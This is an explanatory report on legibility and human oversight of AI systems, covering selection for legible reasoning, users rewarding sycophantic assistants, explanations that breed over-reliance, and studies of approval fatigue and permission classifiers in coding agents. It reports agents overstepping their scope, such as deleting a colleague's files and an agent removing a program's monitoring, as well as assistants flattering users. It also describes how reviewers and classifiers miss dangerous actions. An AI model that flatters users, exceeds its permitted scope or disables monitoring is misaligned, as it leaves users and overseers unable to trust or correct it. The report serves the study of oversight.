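Under the theory, a simple model is likely to exist but not guaranteed. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large Rashomon effect "correlates with" the existence of simple and accurate models. Semenova and colleagues add that proving that a set contains an interpretable model is generally hard, and finding the model can be harder.

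### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records, where each row is a case and each column is a labelled feature. Rudin does not extend the argument to language or vision problems, which she calls "non-noisy" because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that enormously complicated networks dominate these problems.

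Noise alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model can match a complicated one, though. Predicting the next word is noisy, since the same text can continue in several ways, yet large networks do it far better than any model that would fit on an index card. Rudin's argument also requires simple functions that closely approximate the complicated ones, and nobody has found such functions for language.

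Language models may still have a Rashomon effect, but a less helpful one, in which a developer can choose from a vast number of equally good models that are all too complicated to understand. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the effect is even more pronounced in networks with far more adjustable weights than the data require. Two such networks can score the same on a test but work differently inside.

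If readable internals are rare among these models, developers will seldom find them by choosing among finished models. Developers have to constrain training instead, as Madsen and colleagues did with their concept layer and OpenAI's researchers did by removing most of a network's connections.

Written reasoning is more promising, because its legibility varies a lot among models of similar ability. In the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill were almost equally accurate but ranked first and tenth of 12 for how much their reasoning helped weaker models. A developer choosing between these two could get much more useful reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. Choosing Kimi-K2-Thinking over the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, would lower accuracy by 11 percentage points.

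### What an imperfect measure can achieve

Even when legible candidates exist, a developer has to identify them with a score that is only partly right. Suppose the scores and the true legibility of the candidates both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a straight line describes the relationship between them. Then

expected real gain = correlation × expected score of the best candidate

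with both the gain and the score in standard deviations above the average. The best of 10 candidates scores 1.54 on average. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true legibility, the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, enough to make the chosen model more legible than about 78% of candidates.

| Candidates | Expected best score | Real gain at a correlation of 0.5 | Real gain at a correlation of 0.8 |
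|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 helps about as much as using ten times as many candidates. When selecting among whole models, this is a strong reason to improve the test, since few developers could afford to train a leading model 100 times. Candidate answers cost much less to produce, so a developer could generate 100 and keep the one that seems easiest to check.

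A developer who selects for a high test score also selects for whatever else raises the score besides legibility. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with legibility, the part of it unrelated to legibility has a correlation of about 0.87 with the total (√(1 − 0.5²)). The highest-scoring of 10 candidates is therefore 0.77 standard deviations above average in legibility but 1.33 above average in whatever else raises the score. This does no harm if the other part is random error, but if it is a confident tone that makes bad explanations look clear, the developer has selected for that tone more strongly than for legibility.

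Selecting for something that conflicts with legibility makes matters worse. The most accurate of 12 models is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. With the correlation of −0.39 that Roytburg and colleagues report between accuracy and the usefulness of reasoning to weaker models, the expected change in legibility is

−0.39 × 1.63 ≈ −0.64

The chosen model would be less legible than about 74% of the candidates, although nobody wanted that. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because the correlation between the two overall rankings is only about −0.17, which would give a loss of 0.28.

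The reward models in the same study would also be poor at selecting legible reasoning traces. Their scores for individual traces had correlations of between −0.09 and +0.02 with usefulness to weaker models. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 traces would therefore change legibility by between −0.23 and +0.05 standard deviations.

Real candidates may not fit the assumptions. Ten versions saved during one training run resemble one another, so the best of them will stand out less than the best of ten independent models. The correlation may also weaken at very high scores, which are more likely to come from a flaw in the test.

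### What the fox breeders selected

Repeated selection can achieve much more than a single choice. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team reached into each cage and bred the foxes that reacted with the least fear. Only about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation had offspring (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*). Within 8 to 10 generations, many foxes whined and wagged their tails when people approached.

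If tameness follows a normal distribution, parents chosen this strictly are about 1.73 standard deviations tamer than average. Suppose their young inherit a third of that advantage (an invented figure). Each generation then gains about 0.58 standard deviations, and ten generations gain 5.8, as long as the useful variation doesn't run out. To get the same result in one step, a breeder would have to pick the tamest of more than a hundred million foxes.

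The experiment became famous for traits that nobody had selected for. The tame foxes reportedly developed floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur, like many other domestic animals. Biologists call this collection of traits the domestication syndrome. If selecting for tameness really produces the other traits, selecting AI systems for one good quality might also produce other good qualities.

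Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this account. The foxes were not wild when the experiment began. Their ancestors came from farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and some of the animals were already unusually friendly. Several of the supposed side effects had also appeared there first:

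| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on the Canadian farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches became more common in the tame foxes, but Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamest individuals were the most likely to have them. They argue that chance could explain even large differences between the tame and unselected foxes, because both groups descend from few animals. Kistner and colleagues note that the breeders regularly brought in foxes from other farms to limit such accidents, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Their own measurements of 73 skulls still count against the syndrome, because the tame and unselected foxes differed only slightly from each other, while wild foxes differed from both groups about three times as much.

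Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, reply that the critics' criteria are too strict and exclude traits that most domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals share, because it is part of what people mean by "domesticated". *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes that the shared traits result from changes in reproduction.

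For AI, this dispute matters less than what the breeders tested. They recorded how each fox reacted to a person, but not whether the person could predict what the fox would do next. To breed for legibility, they would have had to record people's predictions for each fox and keep the foxes that people predicted best. The tame foxes did become easier to handle, so selection can improve something like controllability. Their kits were also as good as dog puppies at using human gestures, though nobody had bred them for that. This skill helps foxes understand people, whereas oversight requires people to understand AI systems.

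Dogs have a far longer history of living with people, and people still misread them. Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes experiments by Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne in which people judged a dog's emotions mainly from the situation and paid little attention to the dog. The evidence is mixed. *Paw-spective shift*, from the same research programme, cites earlier work in which people read dogs' expressions easily. But the question is still open after thousands of years of selection for friendliness, which suggests that such selection does not reliably produce legibility.

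An AI system that is pleasant to work with may be similarly hard to understand. If an assistant agrees with whatever its user believes, the user can't learn from its agreement whether the belief is true.

### What users reward

People say they want truthful AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, and test whether users reward it. They built four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On factual questions where a user kept pushing for another answer, the accurate assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%.

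About 400 people then each used one of the four assistants, either to discuss political questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Extra flattery did not significantly raise ratings above the ordinary assistant's, perhaps because that assistant already often agreed with users. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly across assistants.

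Buyers can compare several assistants before choosing one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 500 people a similar choice by having them discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable version. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. So these users rewarded a system for seeming to understand them, which doesn't make the system easier for them to understand.

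These were brief conversations about personal matters, where people may reasonably want sympathy, and 45% still chose another version. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with participants rating flattering responses 9% higher in quality and trusting the model behind them more. If developers train on such ratings, each round of user choice can make the next model more agreeable, even if no one intends it.

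Some buyers do pay for legibility. In his reply to Hoadley, Breiman conceded that an interpretable credit score was "a sellable item" for clients who like to know what is going on. He also expected doctors to choose interpretability over accuracy if they couldn't have both. A bank or a doctor may have to justify a decision to others, while a person chatting with an AI about a personal problem usually doesn't.

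The experiments tested conversation, so they don't show what people reward in agents that act for them, but there is reason to expect a similar problem. A buyer comparing two agents will notice at once which one finishes the job without interrupting, but may not learn which one keeps better records until something goes wrong. And if the harm falls on someone else, the buyer has little reason to pay to prevent it.

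## Do explanations and approval requests help people catch errors?

Explanations and approval requests help people catch some errors, but much less reliably than many designers have assumed. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right. Approval requests can become so frequent that people stop reading them. In one large test, paid testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. A buyer who chooses an agent that interrupts less may therefore lose less protection than expected, but may also know less about what the agent did.

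### Explanations can persuade without informing

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A good explanation should prevent this without making people reject correct output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations should produce justified mistrust as well as justified trust, and warns that an explanation can persuade people without improving their understanding.

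In early experiments, people who received explained recommendations from an AI did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's explained recommendations, which was still below the 87% the AI achieved alone.

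Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of a task. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

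On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the others.

The stable total concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's choice improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. An invented example shows how these can cancel out. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise the share of right answers that people accept from 90% to 94%, but lower the share of wrong answers that they correct from 50% to 30%:

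accuracy without explanations = 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 0.836

accuracy with explanations = 0.84 × 0.94 + 0.16 × 0.30 ≈ 0.838

A company that measured only accuracy would see no change, although its staff now catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes. (The book reviews were an exception. Explanations helped people there when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious.)

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

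The result depended more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, combining them with the AI improved on both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human oversight may be less reliable for systems that outperform the people overseeing them.

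The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported on 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

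Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. This could mean that newer explanations are more useful, but explanations that merely made people defer more would also produce larger gains wherever the AI outperformed people. The researchers call the finding exploratory. Experiments that provide explanations may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

### What people do with a model's reasoning

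Reasoning models can show people their chain of thought, or a summary of it, instead of a few highlighted words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the published figures.

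| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In their table, however, people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, mainly because they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The two-sided arguments also made people more suspicious of wrong answers. With about 200 judgements in each group, chance could explain differences of this size. It is safer to conclude that none of the formats helped much, given that tossing a coin would have produced 50% correct judgements.

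People are better at catching errors when the reasoning is short and the error is definite. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted error, to 50 people recruited through university classes. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. When the reasoning began with an explicit plan, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time, although this format was the most popular overall.

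The problems were easy enough for GPT-5 to solve in all six formats, and some formats had more kinds of planted error than others, so the exact differences between formats may not hold elsewhere. Still, what people liked didn't match what helped them, so developers who choose an explanation format by asking users which they prefer may not get the one that helps most.

### The cost of checking

A person has a good reason to check an answer only if the check costs less than it is likely to save:

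value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it

Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, a careful check finds 80% of the errors, and a missed error takes an hour to repair. Checking an answer then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of repair time, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. If the only way to check is to redo a 20-minute task, the user is better off either accepting the answer or doing without the assistant.

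An explanation can help by making an answer easier to check. A person told only that 8,051 is not a prime number might need dozens of divisions to confirm it. If the explanation includes 83 × 97 = 8,051, one multiplication is enough. The highlighted phrases in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not save work in this way, because people still had to do the original task of reading the review to find out whether a phrase represented the whole of it.

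According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations have a poor record because they fail to help people verify answers. Lim and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough. People may skip even a fairly easy check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that links to sources can reduce over-reliance, but that few people examine the evidence behind them.

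The formula also implies that better models make people less careful. If the error rate in the example falls from 5% to 1%, a check is worth only 29 seconds of someone's time. A person might reasonably stop checking at that point, but would then miss the remaining errors. The problem is worse for approval requests, because nearly all of them are for harmless actions.

### The Claude Code study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It described an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate use of a language model) allows or blocks risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most individual and team subscribers would start in this mode. By then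 users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

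The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

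Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment, ran the comparison, and benefits from the conclusion. It sells Claude Code, says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions, and wants its agents to run for hours without interruption. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than working developers, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side blocked, so a reviewer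 who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic supplies some of the missing information elsewhere. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it was not succeeding by blocking everything. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

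Developers also report that they don't always read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "really is exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

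Some requests also contain too little information for even an attentive reader to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned approvals off, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind warning that attackers could wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

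People do much better with fewer requests that describe consequences in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They stopped most attempts to read private messages, but 88% let the agent call an airport to confirm a flight. The unrequested actions were minor, and some participants may have welcomed them, so the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. It still shows that human review need not be as poor as it was in the Claude Code study.

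### What a classifier cannot know

The classifier's 89% came from clearly dangerous commands. An action can also be wrong only because it conflicts with something the user wants but has not said. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files connected with a range of support tickets. Some belonged to a colleague, and the user had not said to leave those alone.

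The agents' automatic checkers let through most of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. The second and third columns of figures come from a rerun in which each checker judged the same recorded actions with and without a sentence stating the limits. Because it was a rerun, the second column differs slightly from the first.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved during the jobs | Approved in the rerun, limits unstated | Approved in the rerun, limits stated |
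|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in its tools' output, so no checker could have known it. Stating the limits reduced how many permitted actions the checkers blocked by mistake. When the agents themselves received the limits and repeated all the jobs, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

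Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

These results suggest that people often help most by telling the system what it is allowed to do. Reviewing dozens of commands one by one is a poor way to provide that information.

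### Why plans may get more attention

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Three differences might explain the gap:

- There are fewer plans. Someone with five minutes to spend on oversight can give one plan all five, or 50 commands six seconds each.
- A plan carries more meaning. "Delete every branch that nobody has used since June" is easier to compare with one's intentions than a line of code that deletes a branch with an obscure name.
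- A plan comes before the work has begun. The user still has the goal in mind, and changing course wastes nothing.

This is only a hypothesis. Users may reject plans because they would prefer a different design, not because they caught an error. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands. People who ask for a plan may be more careful than other users, or have harder tasks.

Two experiments suggest that showing people fewer requests, or organising reasoning around a plan, may not help them catch errors. In Yan's study, some participants wrote standing rules in advance, such as never allowing the agent to delete anything. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. This comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the group with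 rules after the initial random assignment, and because their rules determined which requests they saw. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, people found fewer errors in reasoning organised around a plan than in plain steps, but they were reading finished solutions, not deciding what an agent should do next.

A proper test would plant the same mistake, such as deleting the only backup of a database, in either a plan or a permission request, and randomly assign developers to see one or the other. It would separately vary the number of requests, whether they describe effects or show commands, and whether they arrive before or during the work. If the number of requests matters, developers who see 5 should catch more mistakes than those who see 50. If understanding the requests matters, describing a command's effect should help even late in a session. If timing matters, developers should catch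 fewer mistakes in the same plan when they see it halfway through the work than when they see it before the work starts. The experiment would also have to count how many sound plans developers reject.

Even if plans get more attention, they cannot cover what an agent decides to do later. The OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitoring while moving it to a new setup would probably not have listed that step in advance. But a plan could give a classifier the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing. The person would decide what the agent may do, and the classifier would compare each action with that decision. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tentatively supports this approach, since people and AI did better together when they divided a task between them.

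### The ironies of automation

A classifier may catch more dangerous actions than a person would, but the person may end up knowing less about the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

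People are badly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't watch attentively for rare events for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and a sense of the plant's current state that operators get from controlling it. The failures that automation can't handle are also likely to be unusual, so operators need to know more to deal with them, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

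Permission requests are an example of the first problem, since people have to watch for rare events all day. Auto mode removes that job but makes the second problem worse, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to make decisions when something unusual is happening, after a long stretch without following the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

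Salerno and colleagues found that developers learn what agents do mainly by watching them and reviewing their changes. One interviewee found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone, and another could not tell what its helper agents were doing in the background. The researchers also cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents got further with their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

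Most of Anthropic's testers probably lose little when a classifier replaces approval requests, because people who approve requests without reading them learn nothing from them. Careful reviewers lose more, and even someone who skims the requests may notice that an agent has started working in the wrong folder. None of these studies measured the difference. An experimenter could measure it by interrupting developers in both modes, asking what the agent had changed, and then giving them a fault to repair.

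Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Developers could similarly do part of a job themselves or review one randomly chosen change in detail. They could also receive occasional fake requests like the one in Anthropic's experiment, with immediate feedback. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage so that screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

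## What does interface design teach about openness and user control?

People can control a system without seeing all its workings, as long as they can see what it is acting on, predict what it will do and undo the result. Interface designers learned this decades before AI agents came into wide use. They also learned that a computer that runs anyone's software gives its owner more control but is easier to attack. Asking users to approve each program's permissions turned out to be a weak defence. A stronger defence is to treat a user's choice of a file as permission for the program to open only that file.

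### Direct manipulation against software agents

In 1997, computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT twice debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe a style that some successful programs already shared. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, gives it three principles:

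- The objects that matter to the user stay visible.
- The user points at things or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
- Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect appears at once.

Someone who types a delete command with one wrong character may remove a whole folder and see nothing happen. Dragging a file to the wastebasket instead lets people see which file is moving and drag it back. Visible objects help people notice a mistake, small steps limit the damage, and reversible actions make the mistake easy to undo.

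Shneiderman also argued that people notice things in a good display that nobody would think to program an agent to find. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The limit was 25 days, and many had waited far longer. The plot also contained odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that they were drug arrests made in one county on the same day.

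Maes wanted software that had information about its user's interests, acted without being prompted and kept running while the user did something else. Older interfaces had suited professionals with a limited number of files that they had put in place themselves. By 1997, untrained users faced a web that was enormous, disorganised and constantly changing, and Maes thought that people with too much to do would have to delegate. She said that she wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. Her group had built a marketplace where an agent could sell a second-hand CD for its owner. The owner might tell it to start at $12, accept no less than $9, and hold firm on price until the two-month selling period was nearly over.

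Shneiderman's main objection was that people who couldn't predict a system wouldn't feel responsible for what it did. He also doubted that a computer could work out what people wanted from a vague statement of their goals, and complained that agent designers rarely gave users a way to monitor their agents. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague who didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame used it to photograph one of the debates. Most of the pictures came out blurred because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers.

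Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents would complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts, as long as the part people see stays predictable. Maes also limited her claim to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. People now use agents for tasks well outside that limit, such as deleting files and changing live systems.

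### Which predictions held up

Maes was right that people would delegate to software, although for years they didn't call it an agent. UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), which announces a November 2026 rematch of the debate, describes recommender systems and personalisation as early forms of her idea. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she predicted that almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had then. A programmer with several coding agents now has something like this.

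Shneiderman was wrong about natural language interaction. He said in 1997 that it had not been a success, and listed discontinued products as evidence, but most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen explains part of the appeal in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*. A prompt leaves out most of the details, and the model fills them in plausibly. When the model fills them in wrongly, the user gets something they never asked for, which was Shneiderman's original worry about vague goals. He also predicted that humanlike interfaces would fail, and the popularity of chatbots has proved him wrong. But an interface can be popular and still mislead people about what a machine can do, which was another of his complaints.

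Direct manipulation has held up well for adjusting things that people can see. Pipeline Mag's *The Prompt Box Lost 94% of the Time to the Ordinary Mouse* (2026) describes a study by Parker Ziegler and colleagues in which an editor offered both a prompt box and click-and-drag controls. People typed prompts for only 6% of their edits, mainly to change many things at once or to do something they assumed the controls couldn't do. One near-novice got stuck with the mouse but still avoided the box, unsure whether prompts had to use technical terms. The magazine labels its article AI-generated, so the details should be treated with some caution. The study also used a mapping exercise, which favours the mouse, and coding agents such as Claude Code have spread without a visual workspace. The study's result fits Maes's views as well as Shneiderman's, since people would want to delegate a batch of repetitive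 edits.

In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) still wants more visible choices. He writes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in writing styles and that most users don't know they exist. He proposes a panel beside the prompt with boxes for the goal, style, tone and format, because people find it easier to recognise an option than to recall one. The paper doesn't test the panel. It quotes Chirag Shah, an information scientist, who suggested a design competition to beat the blank prompt for usefulness and learning.

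His warning about monitoring and responsibility seems more justified now. Nielsen notes in *Intent by Discovery* that when an agent chooses the steps, its user changes from an operator into a supervisor, a role Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Passi (2026) sees the same problem in current agents and wants developers to treat overseers' needs as no less important than the agents' capabilities. Even Maes, who remains optimistic about agents, is unhappy with how companies build them. In Rogers's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she calls the engineers "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers.

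### When to act and when to ask

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a compromise two years after the debate. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

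Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of an unwanted action

expected cost of not acting = p × cost of a missed action

Acting is better when p is above the point where the two are equal:

threshold = cost of an unwanted action / (cost of an unwanted action + cost of a missed one)

If an unwanted action does 4 units of harm and failing to take a wanted one does 1, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, the expected harm is 1.2 from acting and 0.7 from not acting, so the program should leave the user alone. At 0.9, the expected harm is 0.4 from acting and 0.9 from not acting, so it should act.

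The threshold depends heavily on how easily the user can reverse a mistake. With invented costs:

| Situation | Cost if unwanted | Cost if missed | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The user can undo the action in a second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The action deletes the only copy of a file | 400 | 1 | 0.998 |

Shneiderman's principle that actions should be easy to reverse also helps agents. A developer who adds a reliable undo command can let an agent act on much weaker evidence of what the user wants.

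Horvitz also allows the program to ask. Suppose the user loses 0.3 in time and attention to each question and always answers correctly. With the original values, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.3, and better than acting when 4 × (1 − p) is above 0.3, so when p is below 0.925. The program should therefore ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.925, do nothing below that range, and act above it. As questions become more annoying, the range shrinks, and it disappears when the loss per question reaches 0.8. Approval fatigue makes asking even less useful, because tired users also give wrong answers.

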